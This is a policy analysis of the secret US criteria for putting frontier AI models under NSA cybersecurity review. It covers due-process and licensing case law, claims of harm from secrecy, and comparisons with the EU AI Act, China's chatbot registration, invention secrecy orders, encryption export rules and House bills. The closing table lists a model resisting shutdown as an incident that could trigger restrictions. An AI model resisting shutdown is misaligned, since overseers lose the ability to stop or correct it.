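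Larkspur has no idea what the threshold is, so it puts the chance at 50% and builds the strong version, which should earn $25 million on average. Suppose Larkspur could have learned from published criteria whether the chance was really 10% or 90%, with each equally likely. At 10% it would build the strong version and expect $29 million. At 90% it would build the weak one and earn $24 million. The average is $26.5 million, so secrecy costs Larkspur $1.5 million. Secrecy may also hurt the government, because in the 90% case Larkspur builds a model that worries officials, when with published criteria it would gladly have built one that didn't.

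### Fuller on publishing the rules

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller makes the best-known argument for publishing rules. He tells the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code but keeps it secret, and his subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot read. Fuller thinks a ruler must publish the rules or at least make them "available to the affected party".

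This criticism does not fully apply to the order, because the order does not tell Larkspur to keep Heron below the threshold and so gives it no rule to follow or break. Officials could also argue, based on Fuller's wording, that they make the rule available to the affected party by answering its questions.

The economist Friedrich Hayek's version of the principle fits developers better. *The Rule of Law* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) quotes him as saying that people should be able to foresee "with fair certainty how the authority will use its coercive powers" and plan their affairs accordingly. On 12 June the government used a coercive power against Anthropic, and no published rule would have helped the company foresee it. The government may not have had a secret rule either. It may have been deciding each case as it came, which is the first of Fuller's ways to fail to make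 law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports the opposing view that modern government needs official discretion, and that it is "extravagant" to treat all discretion as arbitrary. That is a reasonable point about AI, because an official writing a rule in 2024 could hardly have anticipated Mythos Preview. But a published rule could still leave officials some discretion.

### Vague rules and the no-fly list

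American courts enforce a narrower version of Fuller's idea. A law violates due process if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it covers, or so vague that officials can enforce it however they like. Judges tolerate more vagueness in economic regulations and laws with civil penalties, and less in laws that threaten free speech.

In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), four American citizens argued that the criteria for the no-fly list were too vague. One criterion covers anybody who poses a threat of committing a violent act of terrorism and is "operationally capable" of it, but does not specify which journeys, friendships or websites make somebody a threat. Judge Raymond Fisher called this "a valid concern" and wrote that the Constitution might require more precision where practical. He still rejected the claim, because anybody would have known that the conduct the government alleged,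 such as weapons training with militants in Somalia, would raise suspicion. He did not decide whether the criteria were too vague for other people. The same ruling accepted the government's revised procedure for travellers.

The government disclosed the criteria only after the travellers sued. Fisher thought this did not matter, since people need notice of a policy but not the document that summarises it. One of the four travellers learned only that officials had concerns about his trip to Yemen in 2010. The judges read classified evidence that he could not see and concluded from it that he had had fair notice.

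Larkspur would have a better argument than these travellers, because a company cannot use common sense to work out what score on an unseen test will make its model covered, whereas people can see that training with militants looks like terrorism. OpenAI would have a much worse argument, because it has itself rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for hacking, and a party whom a rule clearly covers generally cannot complain that the rule is vague for others.

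A secret threshold can still be precise, such as "at least 24 of 40 tasks," but Larkspur cannot read it. The reported phrase "state-of-the-art" is vague, and publishing the framework would not fix that unless officials also defined the phrase.

Companies do best arguing that they lacked fair warning when the government punishes them for something they have already done. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted the EPA's reading of its rules but cancelled a $25,000 fine because the rules had not given the company fair warning of that reading. Designation carries no fine, so a court would have no similar penalty to cancel.

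### Licences to speak

Courts are much stricter when people need official permission to speak. Birmingham, Alabama, required a permit for marches and let officials refuse one for reasons as vague as "decency" or "convenience". In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a civil rights leader who had marched without a permit, because a law requiring permission to speak needs "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

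According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), later cases added requirements that officials decide promptly, that the applicant be able to go to court, and that the government justify a refusal. Courts relax these requirements when a licence is unrelated to what people want to say, but in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Supreme Court still required standards that a judge could check. A classified threshold would be hard to defend under these cases because a developer could not argue that it had met a standard it had never seen.

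Whether the cases apply to AI models is disputed. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them and discuss them with one another. They think it probably also protects the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the trained parameters, which are instructions to a machine. A developer could answer that these instructions exist to produce language, so a government that blocks them also blocks what the model's users could have written and read.

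Courts have considered a similar argument about encryption. In *Bernstein v. Department of State* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel ruled against export licensing for a mathematician's encryption code, partly because it gave officials too much discretion, but the opinion never became binding precedent. Since then, judges have often upheld restrictions on software by treating them as restrictions on what the software does. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether software or the output of language models is speech.

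The NSA's test measures whether a model can break into computers, which looks much more like conduct than speech. The free-speech argument is a little stronger against the government's demand in June that Anthropic fix Fable 5's filters, because the filters determine which questions the model will answer. In either case, the developer would first have to persuade a court that a review officially described as voluntary was really a licensing requirement.

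### What four people say they cannot decide

The most detailed evidence of harm is in sworn statements that Protect Democracy filed on 1 September with its request for a quick ruling on the framework. An investor, a software founder, a state senator and a publisher each described decisions they could not make properly without the government's documents.

Arthur Rothrock is the founder of Legion LegalTech, the company that sued over Fable 5. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he explains that Legion tunes its software to the behaviour of a particular model, so switching to another sets development back by weeks. He cannot judge which models are safe to build on, or whether to move some of his few engineers onto fallbacks, such as a second supplier or a model running on Legion's own hardware. That work would be worthwhile only if another shutdown is likely. His other developers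 are all in Canada, and the June letter barred foreigners, so he does not know whether his staffing is a risk. He also cannot answer customers who ask whether the government could switch off a model overnight.

Rothrock learned of the June controls when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. None of Legion's launched products depended on the model, so its customers were unaffected, but the company lost 18 days of faster development. Legion dropped its lawsuit after the government lifted the controls, so that case will not settle whether access to a model is an export.

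Tom Chavez runs super{set}, a San Francisco firm that founds AI companies and invests in them. In *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026), he says he cannot judge whether this is the right time to start a company that depends on frontier models, because he doesn't know what could interrupt the supply of those models. Strict privacy laws were not an obstacle to his earlier businesses, since he could read the laws and design products to comply. Some of his companies existed only because published rules had created demand for help with compliance. His firm was nevertheless about to finance two new AI companies and form a third. He presents these as decisions made without the information he needs, but they also show that secrecy had not stopped him from planning to invest.

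*Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026) concerns SB 813, a California bill that would set up voluntary safety standards for AI and independent bodies to check them. According to Becker, legislators could not decide whether the state's standards should adopt the federal framework, add to it or depart from it, because none of them could read it. They also had to consider that federal officials might claim it overrode state law. Becker had already voted for the bill once without knowing what the framework contained. California's deadline for passing bills in an even-numbered year is normally 31 August, so by then the framework could have helped mainly with putting the new law into practice.

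In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix*, Hendrix (2026), who edits Tech Policy Press, says his reporters cannot tell readers which companies are taking part or on what criteria, and cannot compare officials' claims with the text. He does not allege that the government has favoured its friends, but he would like to investigate whether it has and complains that journalists have no way to find out.

All four were helping Protect Democracy show that the matter was urgent, and each would benefit from seeing the documents, although none was paid for the statement. They describe their own difficulties but measure nothing. None estimates lost sales or names a planned company that was never founded because of the secrecy. A comparison of how many software firms paid for a second model supplier before and after June would be better evidence.

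The harm they describe also has more than one cause. Rothrock and Chavez mostly fear another sudden shutdown like the one in June, which the government carried out under export-control law before the framework existed. The framework might not mention shutdowns. Protect Democracy did not ask for the NSA's benchmark or threshold, so the statements are weak evidence that keeping the test itself secret hurts anybody.

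### How a private briefing can favour the companies in the room

Chavez regards the advantage to established companies as the most important effect. He points out that a start-up has no government-relations department and cannot compete for a place on an access list without knowing how officials choose. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations.

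The most direct advantage is in scheduling. A company that attended the August briefing knows whom to contact and roughly what the review involves. Without that information, Larkspur has to plan for the worst case. If it allows 50 days for the review and a briefed rival allows 30, Larkspur launches 20 days later even if officials treat the two companies identically.

Experience adds to this advantage. Suppose a large developer has had two models assessed. One scored 45% on the company's own hacking test and was not covered, while the other scored 70% and was. The company now knows that the threshold probably falls between those scores, and each new model assessed narrows the range. A company with its first strong model has no earlier results to compare. Publishing the framework would not remove this advantage, because the information comes from the results of past assessments.

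Smaller labs told Nolan that buyers could come to prefer closed models as "government-approved", even though the order does not provide for any approval. The coalition led by ARI warned Trump in September that sharing the framework with only the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's biggest firms shape the rules meant to restrain them. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. Stan (2026) makes the same case in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, but relies on that letter and Gold's report, so the paper is not separate evidence.

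The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre generally sceptical of regulation, had given a similar warning on the day Trump signed the order. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, praised the order for keeping the review voluntary. But he thought a process built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only the richest companies could get through. He also thought a future administration might use it to pressure developers over lawful content.

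Stout compared the order to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that had a built-in way for the government to listen in and used a classified encryption method designed by the NSA. The comparison works for secrecy, but the chip is a poor example of a security measure that protects big companies, because much of the computer industry opposed it and hardly anybody bought it. Stout also doubted that any single release added enough risk to justify a review, since models seemed to get better at finding flaws gradually. That argument looks less convincing after AISI's tests on its Zero Energy range, where GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the newer GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

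### The advantage of being left out

Nolan reported that some people in the industry think leaving out open-weight models helps companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they face fewer regulatory obstacles. AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. If a review delays every leading closed model by 30 days, open-weight rivals make up between a seventh and a quarter of that gap with no extra effort.

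The public record so far fits this view better than the fear of favouritism. The known delays caused by the government affected Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, and no small company has publicly reported losing a launch to the review. That may be because small companies have not yet built a model that officials care about. A company also benefits much less from being left out if it does not know that it has been. Larkspur, for example, whose model is closed and nearly as good as the best, has to prepare for a review that may never happen.

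### Few companies near the threshold

Defenders of secrecy can reply that uncertainty about the threshold affects very few developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can assume their best models are covered, and a company making software for dentists can assume its model isn't. Only a developer in between needs the exact figure.

This is probably true today, but more developers will approach a fixed threshold every year. A threshold that moves with the best model may keep the number small, but developers near it will find it harder to predict whether they will fall above or below it. The reply also doesn't address customers' uncertainty. Legion depends on models that are plainly near or above any sensible threshold, and it is still uncertain what officials will do next.

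Defenders can also point out that companies design around a threshold once they know it, as Nvidia did with its chips for China. In the Heron example, published criteria could have led Larkspur to build the weaker version, which would suit officials as long as its hacking skills were really weaker.

### Can a private answer replace a public rule?

The most practical reply is that the order lets a developer ask whether a model under development is covered. One clear answer might be more useful than a long public document.

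A court might well accept designation under unpublished criteria. In 2002 John Gilmore tried to board two flights in California without showing identification. The airlines required him to show it or agree to a closer search, but they could not show him the government directive behind the rule because it was secret. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006), Judge Richard Paez rejected his due-process claim because the rule carried no criminal penalty and airline staff had told Gilmore what it required and how to comply. The judges also read the directive privately and found its standards clear.

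Gilmore, however, learned what he needed to know at the ticket counter, after losing no more than a morning, and could comply by showing identification. Larkspur can't find out whether Heron is covered until there is a model to test. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models close to release, when Larkspur will have spent nearly all the money. If it is told only that Heron is covered, it also won't learn what it would have to change. Paez could add that the identification rule applied to every passenger, whereas the NSA's threshold is meant to distinguish some models from others.

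Private answers can work well under other conditions. An American company planning an unusual deal can ask the Internal Revenue Service how it would tax the deal, and the service will normally stand by its answer. The answer interprets a published tax code, and the company gets it before committing to the deal. Since 1976 the service has also had to publish these rulings with the names removed, so other taxpayers can see whether it treats similar cases alike. The order provides for none of this. Officials do not have to stand by an answer about Heron if the threshold changes, and Larkspur cannot find out what they told a rival with a similar model.

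A private answer might satisfy Fuller's minimum for Larkspur, the affected party, but it would come too late to help with the decision to train. It would not help Legion, because the order lets developers, but not their customers, ask whether a model is covered, and it does not require developers to pass on the answer.

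## Other ways of selecting private technology for security review

Governments singled out private technology for special treatment long before frontier AI, and some publish much more than others about how they choose it. The EU has rules for the largest AI models, and China registers public chatbots. The United States puts secrecy orders on some patent applications and controls exports of encryption. In each case, a company would want to know what brings its product into the category, how officials test it, whether officials will hear the company's case, and how they can change the criteria.

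### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the main test, in *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Larkspur could therefore calculate before training whether a new version of Heron would cross the threshold.

The Act is a broad safety law that leaves national security to the member states. The Council of the EU describes the Act's aim as promoting innovation while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. "Systemic risk" includes large-scale harm to public health or to society as a whole, so a model could qualify without unusual hacking ability. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It does not have to give officials 30 days with the model before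 release, and officials do not help choose its first customers.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, Larkspur must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue at the same time that Heron, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. It might show, for example, that training had gone badly and Heron performed no better than much smaller models. Larkspur has to prove its claim, and if the Commission is not convinced, Heron stays in the systemic-risk category. Article 52 does not set a deadline for the Commission's answer.

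The Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, accepted types of input, benchmark results, autonomy, available tools and number of users. The annex gives these criteria no weights and almost no numbers. One exception is that the Commission presumes a model has a large effect on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. A developer below the threshold can therefore know all the criteria and still be unable to predict the decision.

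The EU's basic definition is no more precise than the one Axios reported for the American framework. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is close to "state-of-the-art". Developers can plan around the European rule mainly because it also includes a numerical threshold.

### Hearings and enforcement in Europe

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and Article 52 of the Act does not mention a hearing beforehand. Article 94 partly fills this gap by applying a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to comment before an adverse decision. The company can also challenge the decision in the EU's General Court.

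After a designation of this kind, the developer has to wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and has to give new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer has to wait another six months before asking again. This is slow for AI, because a model could be well behind the frontier before its developer can ask.

The Commission must publish and keep up to date a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. It does not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act so far. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that ChatGPT was designated on 31 August, but this was under the Digital Services Act, a separate law for online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

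On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The Commission had adopted the procedure two weeks earlier in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Officials can demand access to a model's parameters and source code. They can also make the developer switch off any logs that would record what the testers do, so the EU can keep its test tasks secret from the developer.

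A developer facing a fine gets the Commission's preliminary findings, the documents they mention with confidential parts removed, and at least 21 days to reply in writing. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see these documents in full if they agree not to pass anything on to their client. This resembles the cleared-lawyer arrangement that the Ninth Circuit suggested in *Al Haramain*, except that the EU has written it into a published rule. These rights don't extend to the Commission's internal documents, and they apply to fines, not designations.

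If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a provisional finding that the developer has broken the Act. CCIA Europe (2026), the trade association's European branch, objected in April that the draft of this power went beyond the Act and gave developers no right to be heard. The final version keeps the power, and the article that creates it still does not mention a hearing. The EU could therefore take a model off sale almost as abruptly as the US government did in June, but the Commission, unlike the US government, would have to identify a published rule that the developer seemed to have broken.

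### A threshold that everyone can see is old

The Commission changes the 10^25 threshold or the criteria in Annex XIII by adopting a "delegated act", a published legal act that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block, normally within three months. Because the act is published, officials cannot quietly raise the threshold for a favoured company, and they have not raised it so far.

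*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. That November, CCIA complained to Euronews (2025) that the proposed amendments to the AI Act kept an "outdated" threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) described an internal note from February that prioritised reviewing the threshold but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold within months.

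The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, mainly amended other parts of the AI Act. The Commission's online text of the Act marks no changes to Articles 51 or 52. An undated Commission page, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, describes the threshold as "currently under review".

The EU has kept a number that legislators settled on in 2023, while the United States adopted a published threshold, abolished it and created a classified one. This slowness is a drawback of amending criteria in public. But publication lets France, Germany, CCIA and journalists point to the exact figure they think is wrong, whereas nobody outside the US government can tell whether the NSA's threshold is out of date.

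### China's registration of public chatbots

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service able to influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Earlier rules list forums, chat rooms and live-streaming as examples, along with any other service that lets the public express opinions or organise. This definition is vague, but a company that runs a public chatbot can safely assume the rules cover its service.

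This trigger depends on who uses a model, not on how capable the model is. A Shanghai bank that used Heron only for its own programmers would not have to register it, while a much weaker model in a public app would need registration.

China publishes many details of the test. A technical standard from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, lists 31 risks. The list starts with political offences, such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and also includes discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of privacy. A company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, drawn at random. At least 90% of the model's answers have to be acceptable.

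The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. In random samples of at least 300 questions from each set, the model must refuse at least 95% of the first sample and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. A national standard with the same general approach replaced these requirements in November 2025.

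With these figures, a company can use its own questions to estimate its chance of passing. A model that gives acceptable answers 92% of the time has about a 99% chance of scoring at least 90% on a random sample of 1,000 questions. Luck matters much less in a sample this large than in a 40-task test.

But officials also test models on questions they don't publish. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that CAC officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and other companies on a long list of questions, many of them about politics and President Xi Jinping. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou said its model failed the first time for unclear reasons. The company asked competitors for advice, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months. This account comes from one anonymous employee and is more than two years old, but it suggests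 that a detailed public standard doesn't help much if the regulator can fail a model on different questions without giving reasons.

Developers have few published rights in this process. China's separate rules on registering algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete application or explain what is missing from an incomplete one. China has published no comparable deadline for assessing a large language model. Companies can in principle sue Chinese agencies, but no developer is publicly known to have challenged a failed assessment.

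In practice, a company cannot launch a public chatbot in China without this registration, although the Chinese term for it, *bei'an*, means only putting something on record. Unlike the American government, the CAC publishes the outcomes. It had listed 346 registered services by the end of March 2025, and customers can check whether a product is registered.

The CAC also published a draft of the main rules in April 2023 and took public comments for a month. The final version was milder, with an explicit exemption for models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The committee that writes the technical standards publishes drafts too. The officials' own questions can presumably change at any time, for instance after a political scandal.

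### Secrecy orders on inventions

A patent application has to explain an invention well enough for another expert to build it, and the US Patent and Trademark Office normally publishes the application after 18 months. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block publication. The Federation of American Scientists noted that this power extends even to private inventions that the government does not own or control.

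Patent Office staff compare new applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, a list of sensitive technologies drawn up with the defence agencies. They send possible matches to those agencies, which include the NSA, for review. If an agency then decides that disclosure would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office has to issue a secrecy order.

The government does not generally publish the current list. A 1971 version, since released under FOIA, called for review of solar cells more than 20% efficient. That efficiency was remarkable at the time, but many ordinary rooftop panels now exceed it. The entry may have been removed decades ago, but outsiders have no way of finding out whether today's list contains anything equally out of date.

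The patent applicant is at least told of the secrecy order in writing. The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Violating it can lead to up to two years in prison. The Invention Secrecy Act does not require the agency to give detailed reasons for the order.

An inventor who hears nothing from officials is better off than a developer in the same position. An inventor who wants to apply for a patent abroad must either get a licence or wait six months after filing in the United States. If no secrecy order has arrived by then, the inventor can go ahead. Larkspur, by contrast, had heard nothing by the end of the 30 days and could not tell whether officials had finished.

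The inventor can ask the Patent Office to cancel a secrecy order and, if it refuses, appeal to the Commerce Secretary within 60 days. The regulations provide for a hearing on the appeal. In peacetime, an order lasts a year at a time, so an agency has to decide each year whether to renew it. Agencies usually renew them, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2017).

The Act also provides compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. The agency can offer a settlement, and an inventor who thinks it is too low can take up to 75% of what the agency considers fair and sue for the rest. The loss is difficult to prove because a product kept off the market has no sales figures. Still, under American law, an inventor should not in principle bear the whole financial loss from keeping an invention secret for the country. The AI order has no similar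 provision for a delayed launch.

In fiscal year 2017 the government issued 132 new secrecy orders and withdrew 28, which left 5,784 in force. Of the new orders, 39 concerned private inventors whose work the government had no property interest in. The Federation of American Scientists counted 5,792 orders in force a year later, the most since 1993.

IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a more recent but rougher figure of about 50 secrecy orders for the 600,000 applications filed each year, or one in 12,000. The figure comes from coverage of a lawsuit over whether examiners do national security work, and it is well below the 132 new orders in 2017. Orders may have become rarer, or the two sources may count them differently.

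The Patent Office has released the official totals to the Federation under FOIA. That weakens the case for silence about AI designations. If the government can say how many secret inventions it has without revealing what they are, it could presumably say how many models the NSA has designated. The strongest objection is that there are only half a dozen leading developers, so even a total might let people guess which models were covered.

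The NSA has made mistakes with this power. In 1978 the government issued secrecy orders at the agency's request on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by a group of private inventors in Seattle. The inventors protested publicly, and the government cancelled both orders within months. They did not know what was on the list, but they had written orders to object to, which a developer whose model the NSA has designated may not have.

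These cases do not show that the procedure works for inventors who attract less attention. The Federation of American Scientists reported after fiscal year 2007 that nobody had successfully challenged the constitutionality of secrecy orders on private inventors, even though the orders restrict private speech. Release can also come too late to be useful. When the Federation asked about inventions the government had released in 2018, the Patent Office had no record that any had since received a patent.

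### Encryption and the length of a key

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys an eavesdropper might have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. Key length is therefore a fairly good measure of how hard a well-designed product is to break, and a company can determine it from its own design.

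US export rules have used encryption key length as a measure since the 1990s. At first, companies could get quick approval for many products with keys of up to 40 bits, while products with longer keys faced much tighter controls. The government raised the limit to 56 bits later in the decade. From January 2000, it let companies export most retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Tech Policy Press points out that companies could determine their obligations from published thresholds while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

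Today's control list still uses a 56-bit threshold for common kinds of encryption, and nearly every modern phone and web browser exceeds it. Most of these products no longer need a review before export. Instead, the company classifies the product itself and, in many cases, reports it once a year to BIS and the NSA. More sensitive products, such as equipment that encrypts very fast network traffic, still need a review.

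For these, the company sends technical details to BIS, with a copy for the NSA, and waits 30 days. If BIS has not objected or paused the waiting period to ask questions, the company can export the product to many customers without a licence. The AI order also sets a 30-day period but does not specify when it starts or what the developer may assume when it ends.

If BIS intends to refuse a licence, it normally has to tell the company why, as far as national security allows, and give it 20 days to respond. The company may then appeal within the Commerce Department. The company knows which rule applies to its product, but officials can withhold the NSA's technical analysis throughout, so it may have to argue against a conclusion without seeing the basis for it.

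BIS amends the thresholds through published rules, often after the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a change. This has worked even for new kinds of technology. Newer encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers rely on different mathematics, so the old key lengths were a poor guide to their strength. The control list now describes several of these methods by the mathematical problem each relies on.

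The 40-bit limit also partly supports the argument for secret thresholds. Many people in the 1990s took it as a sign that the NSA could break 40-bit keys easily, and a foreign government could draw the same conclusion and use longer ones. But publication let outsiders show that the limit was far too low. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. Less than two years later, a student at Berkeley broke one in three and a half hours. American companies could then argue that the government was forcing them to export encryption that a student could break.

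AI has no measure like key length that is both easy to count and a good indicator of hacking skill. BIS has had the same problem with its encryption rules, which require closer review of products that can attack or disrupt computer networks but describe those products only in words.

Published thresholds do not protect a company from every surprise. The bureau that publishes the encryption limits also sent Anthropic the letter in June. An encryption company that has followed the published rules could receive a similar letter, though it could show that its product had complied with them until then.

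### How the American AI review compares

Invention secrecy is the closest match for the NSA's process, because in both a defence agency applies criteria that the company cannot read. Under invention secrecy, however, an inventor gets a written order, can appeal it and can claim compensation, and the public gets an annual count of secrecy orders. Officials could fairly argue that a secrecy order needs more safeguards than a voluntary 30-day review because it is compulsory and can last for decades, but that argument depends on developers being free to refuse the review.

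| System | Is the trigger public? | Is the test public? | Is the developer heard? | How do the criteria change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes: 10^25 operations, plus broader criteria without weights | The calculation is; the Commission can keep its own evaluation tasks secret | Yes: it can contest the presumption, and can request reassessment six months after a designation | By published act, which Parliament or the member states can block |
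| China's chatbot registration | Yes, in broad terms | The standard and pass marks are; officials' own questions are not | Few published rights, and no known challenge | Published drafts for rules and standards; no notice for officials' questions |
| US invention secrecy | The legal standard is; the current list of technologies generally is not | No | Yes, after the order: appeal to the Commerce Secretary and a claim for compensation | Officials revise the list without public notice |
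| US encryption exports | Yes: key lengths and product descriptions | No: the government's technical analysis is secret | Yes: normally reasons and 20 days to respond before a licence refusal, then an appeal | By published rule, though BIS can add requirements for one company by letter |
| US review of frontier AI models | Only as "advanced cyber capabilities"; the threshold is classified | No | It can ask whether a model is covered, but the order gives it no right to reasons, a reply or an appeal | Officials can change the test and threshold without public notice |

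## Proposals to publish the rules while keeping the tests secret

Encryption exporters can look up the key length that triggers a government review, but they never see the NSA's analysis. Several proposals would treat AI models similarly. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, set out a detailed version in an August article for Tech Policy Press. She accepts that officials should review powerful models before release and that some testing must stay classified, but she wants them to publish nearly everything else.

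### De Mooy's five questions

| Question | What De Mooy wants |
|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | A public account of the capabilities that count, the standard of evidence and how the NSA's director decides |
| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, after which the developer can release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria |
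| How can a developer object? | Written reasons with narrow redactions, a way to get a restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different authority |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews, their length and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction |

Every review would end in release, release with conditions, limited release, a fixed-length delay to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials who failed to report on their work would have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Repeated failures could end the programme unless Congress renewed it.

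To answer the first question, De Mooy proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by classified tests. She also wants developers to be able to predict a review before a training run ends. Only a compute threshold can make that reliably possible, and she lists several ways around one. A compute threshold could determine which developers have to ask whether their models are covered, and the secret tests could then identify which ones are. Small companies below the threshold would know they were safe from review, but the threshold would also exempt a small model that was very good at hacking.

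De Mooy overstates her case when she calls the appeal rights she proposes the minimum that regulated companies get in every other field, including export controls. An inventor under a secrecy order has no right to detailed reasons, and the letter that shut down Fable 5 was itself an export control.

### Outside assessors and a hazard scale

Mingyan Liu's October paper for the Federation of American Scientists would leave the threshold classified. To make it more trustworthy, she wants the Pentagon to have federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. But the centres she names do much of their work for the Pentagon,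 which includes the NSA. They might catch a badly built test, but they would be a less convincing check on an NSA director who wanted a particular answer.

Her other recommendation is easier to carry out. After consulting the NSA and CISA, NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might be that the applicant runs a water system and has staff who can repair its software. The three customers whom officials rejected in the Larkspur example could then see what they lacked, and NIST would not have to disclose anything about the test.

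*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short paper from November 2026, goes much further. It has no named author, so it is hard to judge how much political support it has. It proposes public hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories, with required safeguards at each level. Within six months, agencies would publish levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies and check the safeguards as the companies built their models.

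A developer would learn more from a level than from a yes or no, because it could see what the next level up would require. But the paper doesn't explain how examiners would assign a model to a level or how a company could appeal. Each new AI model has to be tested, whereas laboratories can look up the biosafety level for a known virus.

### What the bills would do

The first of the three House proposals was the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It used a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to De Mooy, and would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower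 bill on frontier models developed as part of the same effort. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) listed three serious frontier bills on 4 December and did not include the older draft.

The table compares two U.S. House bills, the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* on the same day.

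| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Systems whose training would cost over $100 million at current cloud prices, from companies earning at least $500 million a year from them |
| When officials can restrict a model | When it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | After an incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing at least 10 deaths |
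| Who decides | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA |
| Who can change the threshold | A new Commerce under secretary, by public rulemaking and only upwards | The Homeland Security Secretary, by rule every year |
| Appeal | Hearing at Commerce, then the federal district court in Washington | Petition within 48 hours, and review by the D.C. Circuit |
| Status in December 2026 | In committee; Trahan has a revised version without Obernolte | Introduced 23 July; no reported floor vote |

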